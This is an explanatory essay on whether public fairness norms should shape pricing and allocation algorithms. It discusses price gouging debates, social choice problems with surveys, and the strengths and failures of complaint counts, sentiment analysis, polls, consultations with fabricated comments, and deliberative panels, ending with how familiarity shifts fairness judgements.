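Suppose one rule gives three riders gains of 10, 10 and 0, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5. Two of the three would vote for the first rule, which also has the larger total (20 against 17). Multiplying the gains instead favors the second rule, with a product of 180 against 0, because the first rule leaves one rider with nothing. This method has a weakness in emergencies, when a stranded rider's alternative to an agreement may be a long walk through a storm, so even a very high fare counts as a gain.

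Excluding the public would leave the choice to the designers, a much smaller and often unrepresentative group, so minorities would still be at risk.

Another worry is that people plan around stable rules. A driver who leaves home because the app shows double fares has reason to complain if angry posts lead the company to halve them before she arrives. A patient who has built up priority over three years on a waiting list has more at stake. This is a strong objection to rules that follow daily shifts in opinion, but public debate can also change a rule slowly and with notice. Rahwan compares society's part in the loop to public feedback on legislation rather than on frequent small decisions, though he expects the time between finding a problem and adjusting the policy to shrink. An emergency cap can reflect public norms and still be predictable if the company announces it before the emergency.

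Finally, experts may see drawbacks that the public misses. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that nobody can be well informed about every policy question, and that the public's proper job is to check the use of power. Rahwan accepts much of this, but replies that experts cannot dictate what a society should value, and that those values are the standard for judging the experts' performance.

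There is some evidence for both sides of this exchange. *The Role of Economic Tradeoffs in Explaining Reactions to Price Surges* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2022) reports a survey experiment with 7,612 people in Canada and the United States. Respondents generally disapproved of unregulated price increases, often in strongly moral terms. They were more accepting, and less supportive of regulation, when the survey drew attention to the trade-offs between controlled and uncontrolled prices. They also accepted higher prices more readily if these ultimately improved access to the goods. Some disapproval therefore probably comes from overlooking these trade-offs, which is a reason to inform people before asking their opinion. But the respondents' concern for access is a value, not a mistake for economists to correct, and a survey that drew attention to the people priced out might have moved opinion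 the other way.

Experts also disagree with one another. *Price gouging (2025)*, an economics paper, treats some sharp price increases, such as those for sandbags in a flood, as a real problem. It argues that when neither demand nor supply can respond much, high prices may strain poor buyers and mainly produce windfall profits for sellers.

### What a survey leaves open

A designer who thinks the public's values matter might want to survey people and program the machine with the result. The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Rahwan, one of its creators, reported in 2017 that it had collected over 30 million decisions. He suggested that the findings could help regulators and carmakers understand the psychological barriers to adopting such cars, a much more modest use than programming the cars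 to follow majority opinion.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that society has no single overall view that a survey could simply find. The result depends on whose views count (standing), how researchers find them out (measurement) and how they combine them (aggregation). Baum's paper is about AI in general, but the same choices arise for the Moral Machine and for any survey about fares.

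To illustrate the problem of standing, or whose views count, Baum imagines a car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. Its program gives no weight to the people who breathe the exhaust, even though one study he cites found that programming alone could change a self-driving car's energy efficiency by 13%. A survey of adults omits the quarter or so of humanity under 15. A survey of Uber's customers would omit drivers and people who can't afford the fares.

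How public opinion is measured matters because people's behaviour can contradict their stated views. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her behaviour would speed, while one that followed her stated opinions would slow down. A rider who calls surge pricing unfair but regularly pays it presents the same problem.

Aggregation can fail even when everyone's views are clear. Suppose that three equally large groups of riders rank three ways of dealing with an emergency:

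| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncapped surge | Capped surge | Lottery for rides |
| 2 | Capped surge | Lottery for rides | Uncapped surge |
| 3 | Lottery for rides | Uncapped surge | Capped surge |

Two of the three groups prefer the uncapped surge to the capped one, two prefer the capped surge to the lottery, and two prefer the lottery to the uncapped surge. Whichever rule the company picks, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Asking people how strongly they feel may resolve it, but then someone has to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

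A larger sample solves none of these problems. Thirty million answers reduce random error, but they cannot determine whether children should count. Baum concludes that designers who turn to public opinion to avoid making ethical decisions end up making them anyway. His *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* discusses how interested parties can also try to manipulate the result. Yet Baum grants that consulting society may limit how much designers impose their own views. He also grants that designers who choose an ethical theory by themselves face similar questions, such as whether future generations count. His criticism shows that designers should not treat a survey result as the answer, but it does not rule out consulting the public.

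### Ice after a hurricane

Philosophers have argued for years about a case in which public opinion and economic reasoning seem to conflict. In September 1996 Hurricane Fran left more than a million people around Raleigh, North Carolina, without electricity, and their food, breast milk and insulin would soon spoil. Four men from Goldsboro, an hour away, bought 1,000 bags of ice at $1.70 each, rented two freezer trucks and sold the ice in Raleigh for more than $8 a bag. Residents were reportedly angry but paid. The police confiscated the ice and fined the men under the state's law against price gouging.

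Finestone and Kingston retell the story in *Crisis Prices* and note that officials have usually read the law as allowing increases of no more than 5%. On a bag that normally costs $1.70, this comes to 8.5 cents, or $85 for the whole load, which would hardly have paid for the trucks.

In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) defends sellers like these. He acknowledges that most people think gouging is immoral, but argues that they are largely mistaken. In his view, gouging is morally permissible and does not reflect poorly on a seller's character, and the laws against it are unjustified. High prices attract new sellers and persuade existing ones to stay in a dangerous area. They also encourage buyers to take only what they need, which leaves more ice for people who have insulin to store and less for cold drinks.

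Zwolinski has a second argument, which does not depend on these effects. The four men could have stayed at home without wronging anyone, but that would have helped nobody in Raleigh, while selling ice left willing buyers better off. He argues that if staying at home was permissible, selling the ice at a high price cannot have been wrong. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. It is controversial because the way a person treats others in a voluntary deal can matter even if making no deal would have been acceptable. For example, an employer who has no duty to hire anyone may still wrong women by hiring them at half the pay of men, even if the women are glad to have the work.

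Jeremy Snyder, Zwolinski's main opponent, accepts that high prices ration goods efficiently. But in *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging*, Snyder (2009) argues that efficiency is only a means to giving everyone fair access to enough of the goods that a minimally flourishing life requires, and that high prices undercut this goal by shutting out the poorest. LPE Project's *On Price Gouging and the Non-Ideal Theory of Fair Price* argues that, among people who do manage to pay, the money is worth more to those who have little of it, and a disaster may also have cut off their income. Snyder proposes that merchants limit both their price increases and the quantity each customer can buy.

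Zwolinski (2009) answered that critics must compare market prices with feasible alternatives, and that Snyder's alternative would do worse even by the standard of justice. Limits on price and quantity change who gets the ice without bringing more of it to Raleigh. According to Finestone and Kingston, Zwolinski concedes that a price cap just high enough to attract supplies would be best, but doubts that any merchant or legislator could calculate that level. Snyder concedes that rationing is imperfect, since price caps can create black markets and people can evade quotas by going from shop to shop.

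Much of this disagreement depends on how competitive the market is. Finestone and Kingston note that the case for high prices assumes that sellers compete, and that under a monopoly a price cap can actually increase supply. Suppose that each ride costs a company $20 to provide, and that the number of rides people want is 100 minus the fare in dollars. A company with no competitors makes the most profit by charging $60 and selling 40 rides, for a profit of $1,600. If it cut the fare to sell more rides, it would earn less from the riders who would have paid $60. Now suppose that a regulator caps the fare at $40. The company can no longer raise the fare by offering fewer rides, and it still makes $20 on each one, so it sells 60 rides for a profit of $1,200.

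In a competitive market, by contrast, the fare may have risen because each additional driver is costlier to attract, so a cap means that some of those drivers don't work. Even a monopolist would stop offering rides if the cap were below $20. A real ride-hailing company falls somewhere between the two cases, because it may face little competition for riders but still have to pay drivers more to get them to work.

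Most people think that gouging is wrong, according to Zwolinski himself. Their opinion cannot establish how much more ice will arrive at $8 than at $2. It has more weight on whether a city should accept less ice in total so that poorer households get some, because economic expertise does not settle that. Even if gouging is wrong, a law against it needs further justification. Giberson, in *Price Gouging*, a summary of the exchange between the two philosophers, observes that it may be wrong not to call your mother on her birthday, but nobody needs a law requiring the call. A state can also have good reason to regulate conduct that is not wrong in itself, such as driving on the left.

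### Evidence, limits and authority

Zwolinski could agree that a seller should listen to the public and still deny that the public should set the price. "Influence" can refer to at least three roles for public norms, which need different arguments.

The people in charge of a rule can treat a norm as evidence about what is right, and may still decide against it. In Raleigh, a seller might take the residents' anger as a reason to reconsider the price of ice. A norm can also be a limit, which rules out some options and leaves the owner of the algorithm free to choose among the rest. A norm against charging more than three times the usual price would let sellers choose any price up to that. Or a norm can have authority, so that what the public decides through a recognised procedure settles the matter, even for those who think the decision is mistaken. A public vote to distribute the ice by lottery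 would take the decision away from sellers.

| Argument | What it implies for the role of public norms |
|---|---|
| Designers cannot foresee every value | Supports treating them as evidence |
| Values change during use | Supports treating them as evidence that a rule needs review |
| People subject to a rule have a claim to influence | Supports a limit or authority, depending on how easily people can leave |
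| Belief does not make a price fair | Rules out treating them as conclusive evidence, but not authority |
| Majorities can wrong minorities | Requires rights that restrict whatever authority the public has |
| People plan around stable rules | Favours limits announced in advance |
| Experts see costs that others miss | Weakens them as evidence about consequences more than about values |

Recognising a limit takes less knowledge than designing a whole rule. A rider may be sure that a fivefold fare after a shooting is unacceptable without knowing what the fare should be. This fits Lippmann's view of the public as a check on power. But a limit can do harm, as Zwolinski would insist, because riders who feel sure that a fare is outrageous may not know how many drivers it brought out.

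Giving public opinion authority over the rule needs the most justification, because someone has to identify the public that is entitled to decide and give it a fair procedure. Neither a survey nor a trending complaint does that.

### Companies, platforms and public bodies

A firm with many competitors can treat public norms mainly as evidence. Customers who dislike its prices can go elsewhere, and the efficiency argument for letting prices move is strongest under such competition. The firm must obey the law, but it does not need the public's permission for every change to its algorithm.

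This assumes that customers know how a company is treating them. Instacart's shoppers could have used another service, but they couldn't see that other people were getting lower prices, so competition gave the company little reason to end its tests. Competition can also disappear within minutes. Zwolinski himself accepts that markets are inappropriate when only one boat can reach a drowning person and its captain could demand $1 million for the rescue. A company that competes for riders on an ordinary evening may have the only available cars during a flood. Its rule should therefore include a limit for such emergencies, set in advance.

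A dominant platform is in something like that position all year. Its users have few alternatives, which strengthens their claim to influence, and a price cap may increase supply instead of reducing it. Both are reasons to treat well-established public norms as limits on what the platform may do. If DoorDash completes its purchase of Instacart, for example, the case for holding the company to Instacart's promise of equal prices will be stronger than when the two competed. The size and nature of the seller may also matter. Brake (2020) argues that price gouging violates a duty to help people when helping is easy, that the law may enforce this duty, and that gouging by a corporation differs morally from gouging by an individual entrepreneur. None of this gives the public authority to set every fare. A platform's users have no procedure for deciding together, and a regulator or legislature is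 better placed to set a binding limit on their behalf.

The case for giving the public authority over the rule is strongest when a public body uses it, for example to allocate donated organs or hospital beds. The body acts in the public's name, patients usually cannot go elsewhere, and no owner's freedom to set terms has to be weighed against the public's authority. The public or its representatives may therefore decide the rule's aim, provided that the rule respects patients' rights and the procedure is fair. They have no such authority over medical facts. In the earlier example of four patients and one intensive-care bed, the public could decide whether to favour the patient who would gain most or the one most likely to die without help, but doctors should judge how much each patient would gain.

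## Measuring what the public thinks is fair

A company or regulator can measure what the public thinks is fair by counting complaints, analyzing social media posts with software, commissioning a survey, holding a formal consultation or convening a panel of citizens. These methods cover different people and collect different information, so they can produce contradictory results about whether the same price is fair.

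| Instrument | Whom it counts | What it measures | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint count | People who notice a problem and report it | Reported dissatisfaction | Some groups report much less than others |
| Sentiment analysis | People who post, in proportion to how much they post | The tone of their words | A few heavy users dominate, and tone exaggerates feeling |
| Representative survey | A sample that resembles the population | Answers to set questions | Wording changes the answers |
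| Formal consultation | Anyone who responds | Arguments, information and stated positions | Campaigns and fake responses swell the numbers |
| Deliberative panel | A small group, usually chosen by lottery | Views after study and discussion | Few people take part, and organisers choose what they hear |

### Complaint counts

People complain about a practice only if they know about it. Lake Research Partners' *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) describes three online discussions held in April for an advocacy group, the American Economic Liberties Project. Some participants recognised "dynamic pricing" in airfares and ride-hailing apps, but almost nobody knew that companies could use personal data to set prices. A company could therefore use surveillance pricing on millions of customers and receive hardly any complaints.

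A rising number of complaints is also hard to interpret. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for the increase. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) instead attributes it to ordinary people who used AI tools to file complaints. *Democratic Senators Seek CFPB Revival After Complaint Surge* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a Guardian analysis that linked rising complaints to enforcement cases the agency had abandoned.

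If credit repair firms are behind the increase, many of the extra complaints are weak evidence of how lenders behave. If AI tools are behind it, people may be reporting problems they used to put up with in silence. If the cause is abandoned enforcement, some companies may be treating customers worse. All three explanations may be partly true, and the total number of complaints doesn't show how much each contributes. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of complaints to see who sent them and what happened.

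### Two districts with the same problem

Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, each suffer 100 equally serious harms in a year. Northside's residents report 40 of theirs to the city, and Southside's report 10. If the city divides its help in proportion to reports, Northside gets 80% of it.

The correction is to divide by the reporting rate:

estimated harms = reported harms ÷ share of harms that people report

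Dividing each district's reports by its reporting rate gives 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 harms for Northside and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for Southside, so each district gets half of the help. But the city doesn't know the reporting rates. Ten reports from Southside could mean 100 harms with 10% reported, or 25 harms with 40% reported.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to estimate the rates from repeat reports about the same incident. They applied it to New York's 311 system, which residents use to report problems such as potholes and fallen trees. The first report shows that a tree has fallen. If more reports about the same tree follow quickly, people in that area are probably quick to report things. The basic estimate is:

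reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ total time observed after the first reports

The clock starts at the first report because nobody knows when the tree fell. It stops when the city responds, or after a fixed period.

In the example, suppose that every harm lasts ten weeks and that reports arrive at random at a constant rate. Northside's 40 reported harms would then bring about 11 repeat reports on average, over a combined 217 weeks of observation. That is 0.051 reports per harm per week. The chance that anyone reports a given harm during its ten weeks is:

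1 − e^(−0.051 × 10) = 40%

Southside shows that the method needs the most data where people report least. Its ten reported harms would lead to about half a repeat report on average, and in most years there would be none. The estimated reporting rate would then be zero, and the city could not calculate the number of harms. Smaller errors matter too. If the city thought that Southside reported 20% of its harms, it would estimate 50 harms there and send the district only a third of the help.

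Liu and colleagues had much more data than this, with over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 to two Chicago departments. In New York, they estimated that problems with street trees waited about twice as long for a first report in Queens as in Manhattan:

| Problem | Average wait in Manhattan | Average wait in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
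| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

These estimates compare trees of the same size, condition and assessed risk. The gaps between smaller areas were wider, with some neighbourhoods reporting problems three times as fast as others. New York neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population tended to report faster. The city's own response times added to the difference. The highest-risk problems typically took up to 2 days from occurrence to repair in Manhattan, and up to 14 in Queens. The parks department was considering more inspections in areas where people report slowly.

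The method assumes that people report independently of one another, and it requires the city to record repeat reports. That suits a fallen tree, which many strangers walk past. Liu and colleagues warn that the method does not easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in an apartment. It is also hard to apply to prices. A personalised price appears on one customer's phone, so there may be nobody else to report it. Many riders see the same surge price, but their reports are not independent if they have read each other's posts.

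A city can also check reports against evidence that doesn't depend on who complains. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, combined 311 reports with much scarcer government inspection ratings and found that the two together predicted an area's true condition better than either alone. For prices, the equivalent of an inspection is an audit like the one that exposed Instacart's tests.

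*Scaling the Queue* (2026), a paper on classifying New York complaints, notes that a fairness measure based on complaint volume inherits differences in reporting unless someone corrects them first. The correction therefore has to come before the rule uses the data. Even a perfect correction only estimates how many harms occurred, and people may still disagree about whether the rule behind them is unfair.

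### Sentiment analysis of social media

Sentiment analysis uses software to sort posts by tone, such as positive, negative or neutral. A company can follow the results hour by hour, which no survey allows. But the software counts posts, and a small number of people write most of them. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online.

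Suppose 1,000 riders use a social network. The 100 most active write 900 posts about a fare, and the other 900 riders write 100 posts between them. If 80% of the active riders and 30% of the others think the fare is unfair, and their posts reflect this, then 75% of the posts will call it unfair, although only 35% of the riders think so. If the 100 posts came from 100 different people, counting each author once would lower the figure to 55%, but would still leave out the 800 riders who wrote nothing.

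Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, review other researchers' work and argue that this kind of imbalance gives people a false idea of social norms. The blogger Assistant Village Idiot (2026), in *The Influence of Extreme Outliers at Volume*, quotes a passage reporting that 3% of active accounts are toxic but produce 33% of all content, and that 1% of communities start 74% of online conflicts. These figures are about hostility in general, so they don't show how unrepresentative a debate about fares would be. Still, social media can distort what people believe others think without changing their own views.

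Readers also misjudge the feelings behind a post. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) used software to find Twitter users who had just posted about contentious American politics. Within 15 minutes, the researchers asked these users to rate how outraged they had felt while writing, on a seven-point scale. Other people then read the tweets and rated the users' outrage on the same scale.

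| Study | Authors | Observers | Average overestimate of outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 110 | 0.59 points |
| 2 | 200 | 190 | 0.58 points |
| 3 | The same 200 | 350 | 0.62 points |

Observers overestimated outrage but not happiness. Those who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2.

In a further experiment, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 600 people to read one of two simulated Twitter feeds. The people who wrote the tweets had reported the same level of outrage in both feeds, but earlier observers had overestimated it much more in one feed. Participants who read that feed thought the whole network was angrier.

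The overestimates are modest, and some of the gap may come from people who tweeted and then played down their anger when a university asked. The tweets were also about politics in 2020, not prices. Still, a manager who judges the public mood by scrolling through angry posts could easily make the same mistake.

Software might not do better, because it could measure the outrage in a post accurately and still overstate what the writer felt. Brady and colleagues cite earlier research, including their own, which found that users whose expressions of outrage get likes and shares learn to express more of it over time.

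### Representative surveys

A survey can reach people who would never complain or post. For Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), researchers interviewed 2,272 American adults in February, online and by phone, in English and Spanish. They weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, race, education and other characteristics. The margin of error was about 2.5 percentage points. One set of questions asked whether it was fair for theme parks to set ticket prices in four different ways:

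| Basis for the price | Fair | Unfair | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How busy the day is likely to be | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| When the customer buys the ticket | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| How much the customer has spent at the parks before | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Personal information, such as race, income or address | 6% | 83% | 10% |

Americans are divided over prices that change with demand or the time of purchase, but most reject prices that depend on who is buying. A company that saw only angry posts about "dynamic pricing" could miss this distinction.

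The last question is flawed because it lists race as an example of personal information. Many people who would condemn a racial surcharge might tolerate a price based on their browsing history, and we can't tell from the survey how many. The question about past spending describes a practice closer to what a retailer might do, and 68% called that practice unfair.

Other polls show how much people's answers depend on the way a practice is described. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026), nearly 80% of voters said it was unfair to set prices using personal data, and 72% would accept smaller discounts on average if everyone got the same price. But 83% in the same poll supported loyalty programmes that offer personalised discounts, according to *Is your store spying on you in order to change the price*.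 Support fell to 51% once respondents learned how companies use the data. Personalised discounts also mean that people pay different prices, so many voters seem to have supported a practice they had rejected when it was described differently.

Groundwork Collaborative campaigns against surveillance pricing, but Consumer Reports used plainer wording and found disapproval similar to that in Groundwork's main result. Talker Research's *Surveillance pricing* asked how concerned people were, offering a neutral answer, and found 62% concerned and 28% neither concerned nor unconcerned. This is compatible with the other polls, because people can think a practice is unfair without worrying about it.

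In surveys on this subject, as in the focus groups, many people first hear of the practice when they are asked about it, so their reactions may change once they know more. Consumer Reports asked respondents only for their own opinions of ticket prices, not what they thought other people would say, so its results alone don't establish a public norm.

### Formal consultations

In a formal consultation, a public body publishes a proposal and invites anyone to respond. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that US law directs federal agencies to the substance of the arguments and does not require them to consider how many comments they receive. One comment that identifies an error in a proposal can deserve more attention than 10,000 identical letters.

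Reporters and politicians often treat the number of comments on a government proposal as a measure of public opinion, even though it has been easy to falsify. Until September 2026, the US government's comment website, regulations.gov, let people who attached a file enter how many people or entities it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to over a million by the next day. The press had reported 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules, but the government had posted only about 164,000.

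A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted does not prove that anyone cheated. The Environmental Protection Agency received 121,798 comments on a water rule and posted 2,095, largely because it posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. An innocent explanation is harder to find for a maintenance order about a single aircraft model, which was listed with 656,575 comments received and 4 posted.

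### Fabricated comments

The best-known case of faked public comments came in 2017, before modern AI chatbots, when the Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on repealing net neutrality, the rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 8.5 million came through a campaign by the largest broadband companies, and that one college student apparently submitted 7.7 million.

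Both sides' comments included fakes. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), the broadband companies paid marketing firms more than $4 million to collect comments supporting repeal, and the investigation found no evidence that the companies knew directly of the fraud. A sponsor can therefore pay for public comments without knowing whether they are real.

In recent cases it's often unclear what AI contributed. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. It usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but more than 20,000 opposing the fees came through CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, says that staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied,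 and three knew nothing about the messages. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate them.

Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The emails' effect on the decision is also uncertain. The board rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. People at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the result, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court, and many of the roughly 250 people at the meeting opposed the rules. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

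A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026) summarises a San Francisco Chronicle investigation, which found that an AI software company had emailed at least 85 comments against phasing out gas water heaters. Ten people named on the comments said they had not authorised them.

The clearest evidence that fake responses can reverse a result comes from Britain. In 2023 the government consulted on smoking and vaping, including limits on disposable vapes. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, as the work of bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives the effect:

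| Responses included | Position on limiting disposable vapes |
|---|---|
| All 118,756 | 81.3% against |
| The 27,921 that the department considered genuine | 79.6% in favour |

The department removed the bot responses, and the ban went ahead. These bots were easy to spot because they ticked multiple-choice answers without writing any text and sent many identical responses from a few internet addresses. The Guardian described them as AI, but the study does not identify what technology produced them or who was responsible. The department did not disclose its methods in detail, so the researchers could not check its classification.

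Newer tools remove some of those clues. CiviClick's website advertises help with writing customised letters, which are harder to recognise as one campaign than identical copies. Identity checks would catch more fakes but also discourage real people from responding.

The damage a fake comment does depends on how the agency uses it. A sound argument is still sound if a program wrote it. But a false account of personal experience, such as a homeowner's made-up bill for replacing a furnace, can mislead officials about the facts. If the agency treats comments as votes, each invented person adds a vote. Fabricators have much less to gain if the agency uses consultations to collect arguments and surveys to measure opinion.

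Mass campaigns can also involve real people. In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came through campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny. People who sign a standard letter may fully agree with it, but their number doesn't show what everyone else thinks.

### Deliberative panels

A deliberative panel is a small group of people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. They study the evidence, question experts and discuss the issue before giving their views. In one version, deliberative polling, researchers survey the participants before and after the discussion to see whether it changed their minds.

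Deliberation is useful when first reactions overlook trade-offs, as some probably did in the experiment on price increases by Elias and colleagues. A panel on emergency fares could examine how many extra drivers surge pricing attracts, hear from riders who can't afford it, and compare a fare cap with free buses. Ordinary focus groups, like those on surveillance pricing, record people's reactions without asking them to work towards a judgement.

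The organisers have considerable power over the result because they choose the experts, write the briefing and decide which options to discuss. A ride-hailing company that ran its own panel could make a cap look reckless without saying anything false. Many people also decline the invitation, and those who accept may have more free time or a stronger interest in politics. Even a random panel of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a vote of 28 to 22 would not show which side most people would take after the same discussion.

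A panel's conclusion can also differ from current public opinion, because the public has not attended the sessions. If a panel accepts surge pricing after a week of study, riders may still be furious when they see the higher fare. Their anger is better evidence of the norm they now hold than the panel's conclusion is, though the panel's reasons are still evidence about what the rule should be.

### What surveys and complaints reveal about personalised pricing

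A survey on personalised pricing includes people who accept the practice and people who have never heard of it, so unlike a count of complaints, it can estimate what share of the public objects. It can also separate practices that complainers might group together. Consumer Reports did this with theme parks.

Surveys could help with enforcement too. The FTC's draft policy calls personalised pricing "a long-established norm" in some markets but contrary to customers' reasonable expectations in many others. A survey that asked about airlines, car dealers and supermarkets separately could show which group each belongs in. Complaints would be a poor guide, since people who don't complain may either expect personalised prices or not know they are getting them.

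Complaints can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. They come with a date, a place and often a screenshot, so a company can check them against its records. Lyft credited the public with alerting it to the situation in Brooklyn, and no survey could have done that the same morning. Those who gave reasons were almost evenly split over whether the surge there was fair.

Complaints are also better than surveys at exposing serious harm to a small group. If a pricing algorithm overcharged one customer in a thousand, a survey of 2,272 people would include about two of them, and their answers would barely change the average. A company with 10 million customers would have 10,000 people with a reason to complain, if they could tell they had been overcharged.

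## How algorithms change the norms by which they are judged

Surveys and complaint counts show what people think is fair today, when they may already have been paying an algorithm's prices for years. If those prices have changed what they consider normal, a company that follows public opinion is partly following the effects of its own earlier decisions. How far this happens depends on how people judge prices.

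### The reference price

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, described short scenarios by telephone to randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver. In the best-known one, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard this question, 82% called the increase unfair. Other scenarios drew very different answers:

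| What the seller does | Share calling it unfair |
|---|---|
| A grocer passes on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce | 21% |
| A factory keeps all the savings when its tables become $20 cheaper to make | 47% |
| During a shortage, a car dealer who has charged the list price adds $200 | 71% |
| During a shortage, a car dealer ends a $200 discount and charges the list price | 42% |
| A landlord adds $40 to the planned rent after learning that the tenant has taken a job nearby | 91% |

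Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern with a principle they call dual entitlement. Buyers feel entitled to a reference price, the price they treat as normal, and they accept that the seller is entitled to a reference profit. A seller may raise the price to protect that profit, as the grocer does, but not to increase it at the buyer's expense, as the hardware store does. The seller may also keep the savings when its costs fall, because this takes nothing from the buyer.

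The two car dealers raise their prices by the same amount, but some people see the second increase as the end of a favour. Whether an increase seems fair therefore depends largely on which price people take as the reference. This may be the market price, the posted price or the price they last paid, unless the seller had made clear that that price was temporary.

Kahneman and colleagues stress that people judge fairness against the reference price because it is normal, "not necessarily because it is just". They cite psychological research suggesting that people tend to accept any stable state of affairs eventually, because alternatives stop coming to mind. A price that people first resent can therefore become the standard by which they judge other prices. The surveys did not follow anyone over time, so they could not show this happening. But people's views of what a firm should do were close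 to their predictions of what it would do. People may adapt their norms to firms' behaviour, or firms may adapt their behaviour to the norms.

Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, separated the two possibilities with experiments on 444 people. In the main experiment, participants spent 15 rounds in a market where "proposers" offered "responders" a share of 100 chips worth money. In some markets two proposers competed for one responder, and the offers became generous. In others two responders competed for one proposer, who kept most of the chips. Everyone then played 15 rounds in pairs. The responder named the lowest offer they would accept, and if the proposer offered less, both got nothing.

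In the first of these later rounds, responders used to generous offers demanded 36% more than those used to poor ones. The difference had shrunk by only about half after 15 rounds. Herz and Taubinsky estimated from two further experiments that half to three-quarters of the effect came from seeing what offers were usual, and the rest from participants' own earnings. A price might therefore change the norm even among people who see it but don't pay it. However, laboratory games are short, and dividing chips differs from buying groceries.

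### Does familiarity make a practice acceptable?

Airlines began varying their fares systematically in the 1980s, and hotels followed. The practice, called yield management or revenue management, adjusts prices to earn as much as possible from a fixed number of seats or rooms. *Perceived Fairness of Yield Management* (Kimes, 1994) compared how fair people thought it was in airlines, where it was familiar, and in hotels, where it was newer. In late 1992, Kimes left about 500 questionnaires in the rooms of a hotel in Ithaca, New York, and got 118 back. Half asked about airlines, and half asked the same questions about hotels.

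Guests rated an advertised 10% surcharge for late booking at 3.0 for airlines and 4.29 for hotels, on a scale from 1 (highly acceptable) to 7 (highly unacceptable). Kimes suggested that travellers had come to see the airlines' practices as normal, though perhaps not as fair. In 2001 Kimes and Breffni Noone repeated part of the survey at the same hotel and found no significant differences between the two industries.

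| Practice (airlines and hotels together) | 1992 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more for late booking, advertised | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 10% more for late booking, not advertised | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Discounts only for customers who push for them | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| An advertised special rate, but only for customers who ask | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Two neighbours pay different prices because one booked earlier | 3.3 | 3.1 |

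Only the changes in the first and third rows were statistically significant. The advertised surcharge became clearly acceptable, while the secret one remained almost as unpopular as before. The second survey had only 65 replies, so it would probably have missed a gap between airlines and hotels of less than about one point. The guests were also unusually forgiving, since about 60% of those in the first survey did not pay for their own business travel.

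*The Moderating Role of Familiarity in Fairness Perceptions of Revenue Management Pricing* (Wirtz and Kimes, 2007) reports two experiments on how familiarity with a pricing practice affects judgements of its fairness. When people did not know a practice well, their judgements depended strongly on how the seller presented the price and on whether they came out ahead, but neither had a significant effect when they knew the practice well. This suggests that people on the losing side of a familiar practice may stop judging it more harshly than the winners do, which matters to anyone who relies on complaints.

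Evidence from restaurants is less consistent. *Perceived fairness of revenue management practices in casual and fine-dining restaurants* found that diners who knew more about such pricing thought it fairer, although people who don't mind it may encounter it more often. Kimes reported in QSR Magazine that diners rated most kinds of variable pricing as fair and objected only to charging more for a better table. But EHL, a hospitality school, found that customers rejected most of the practices it asked about.

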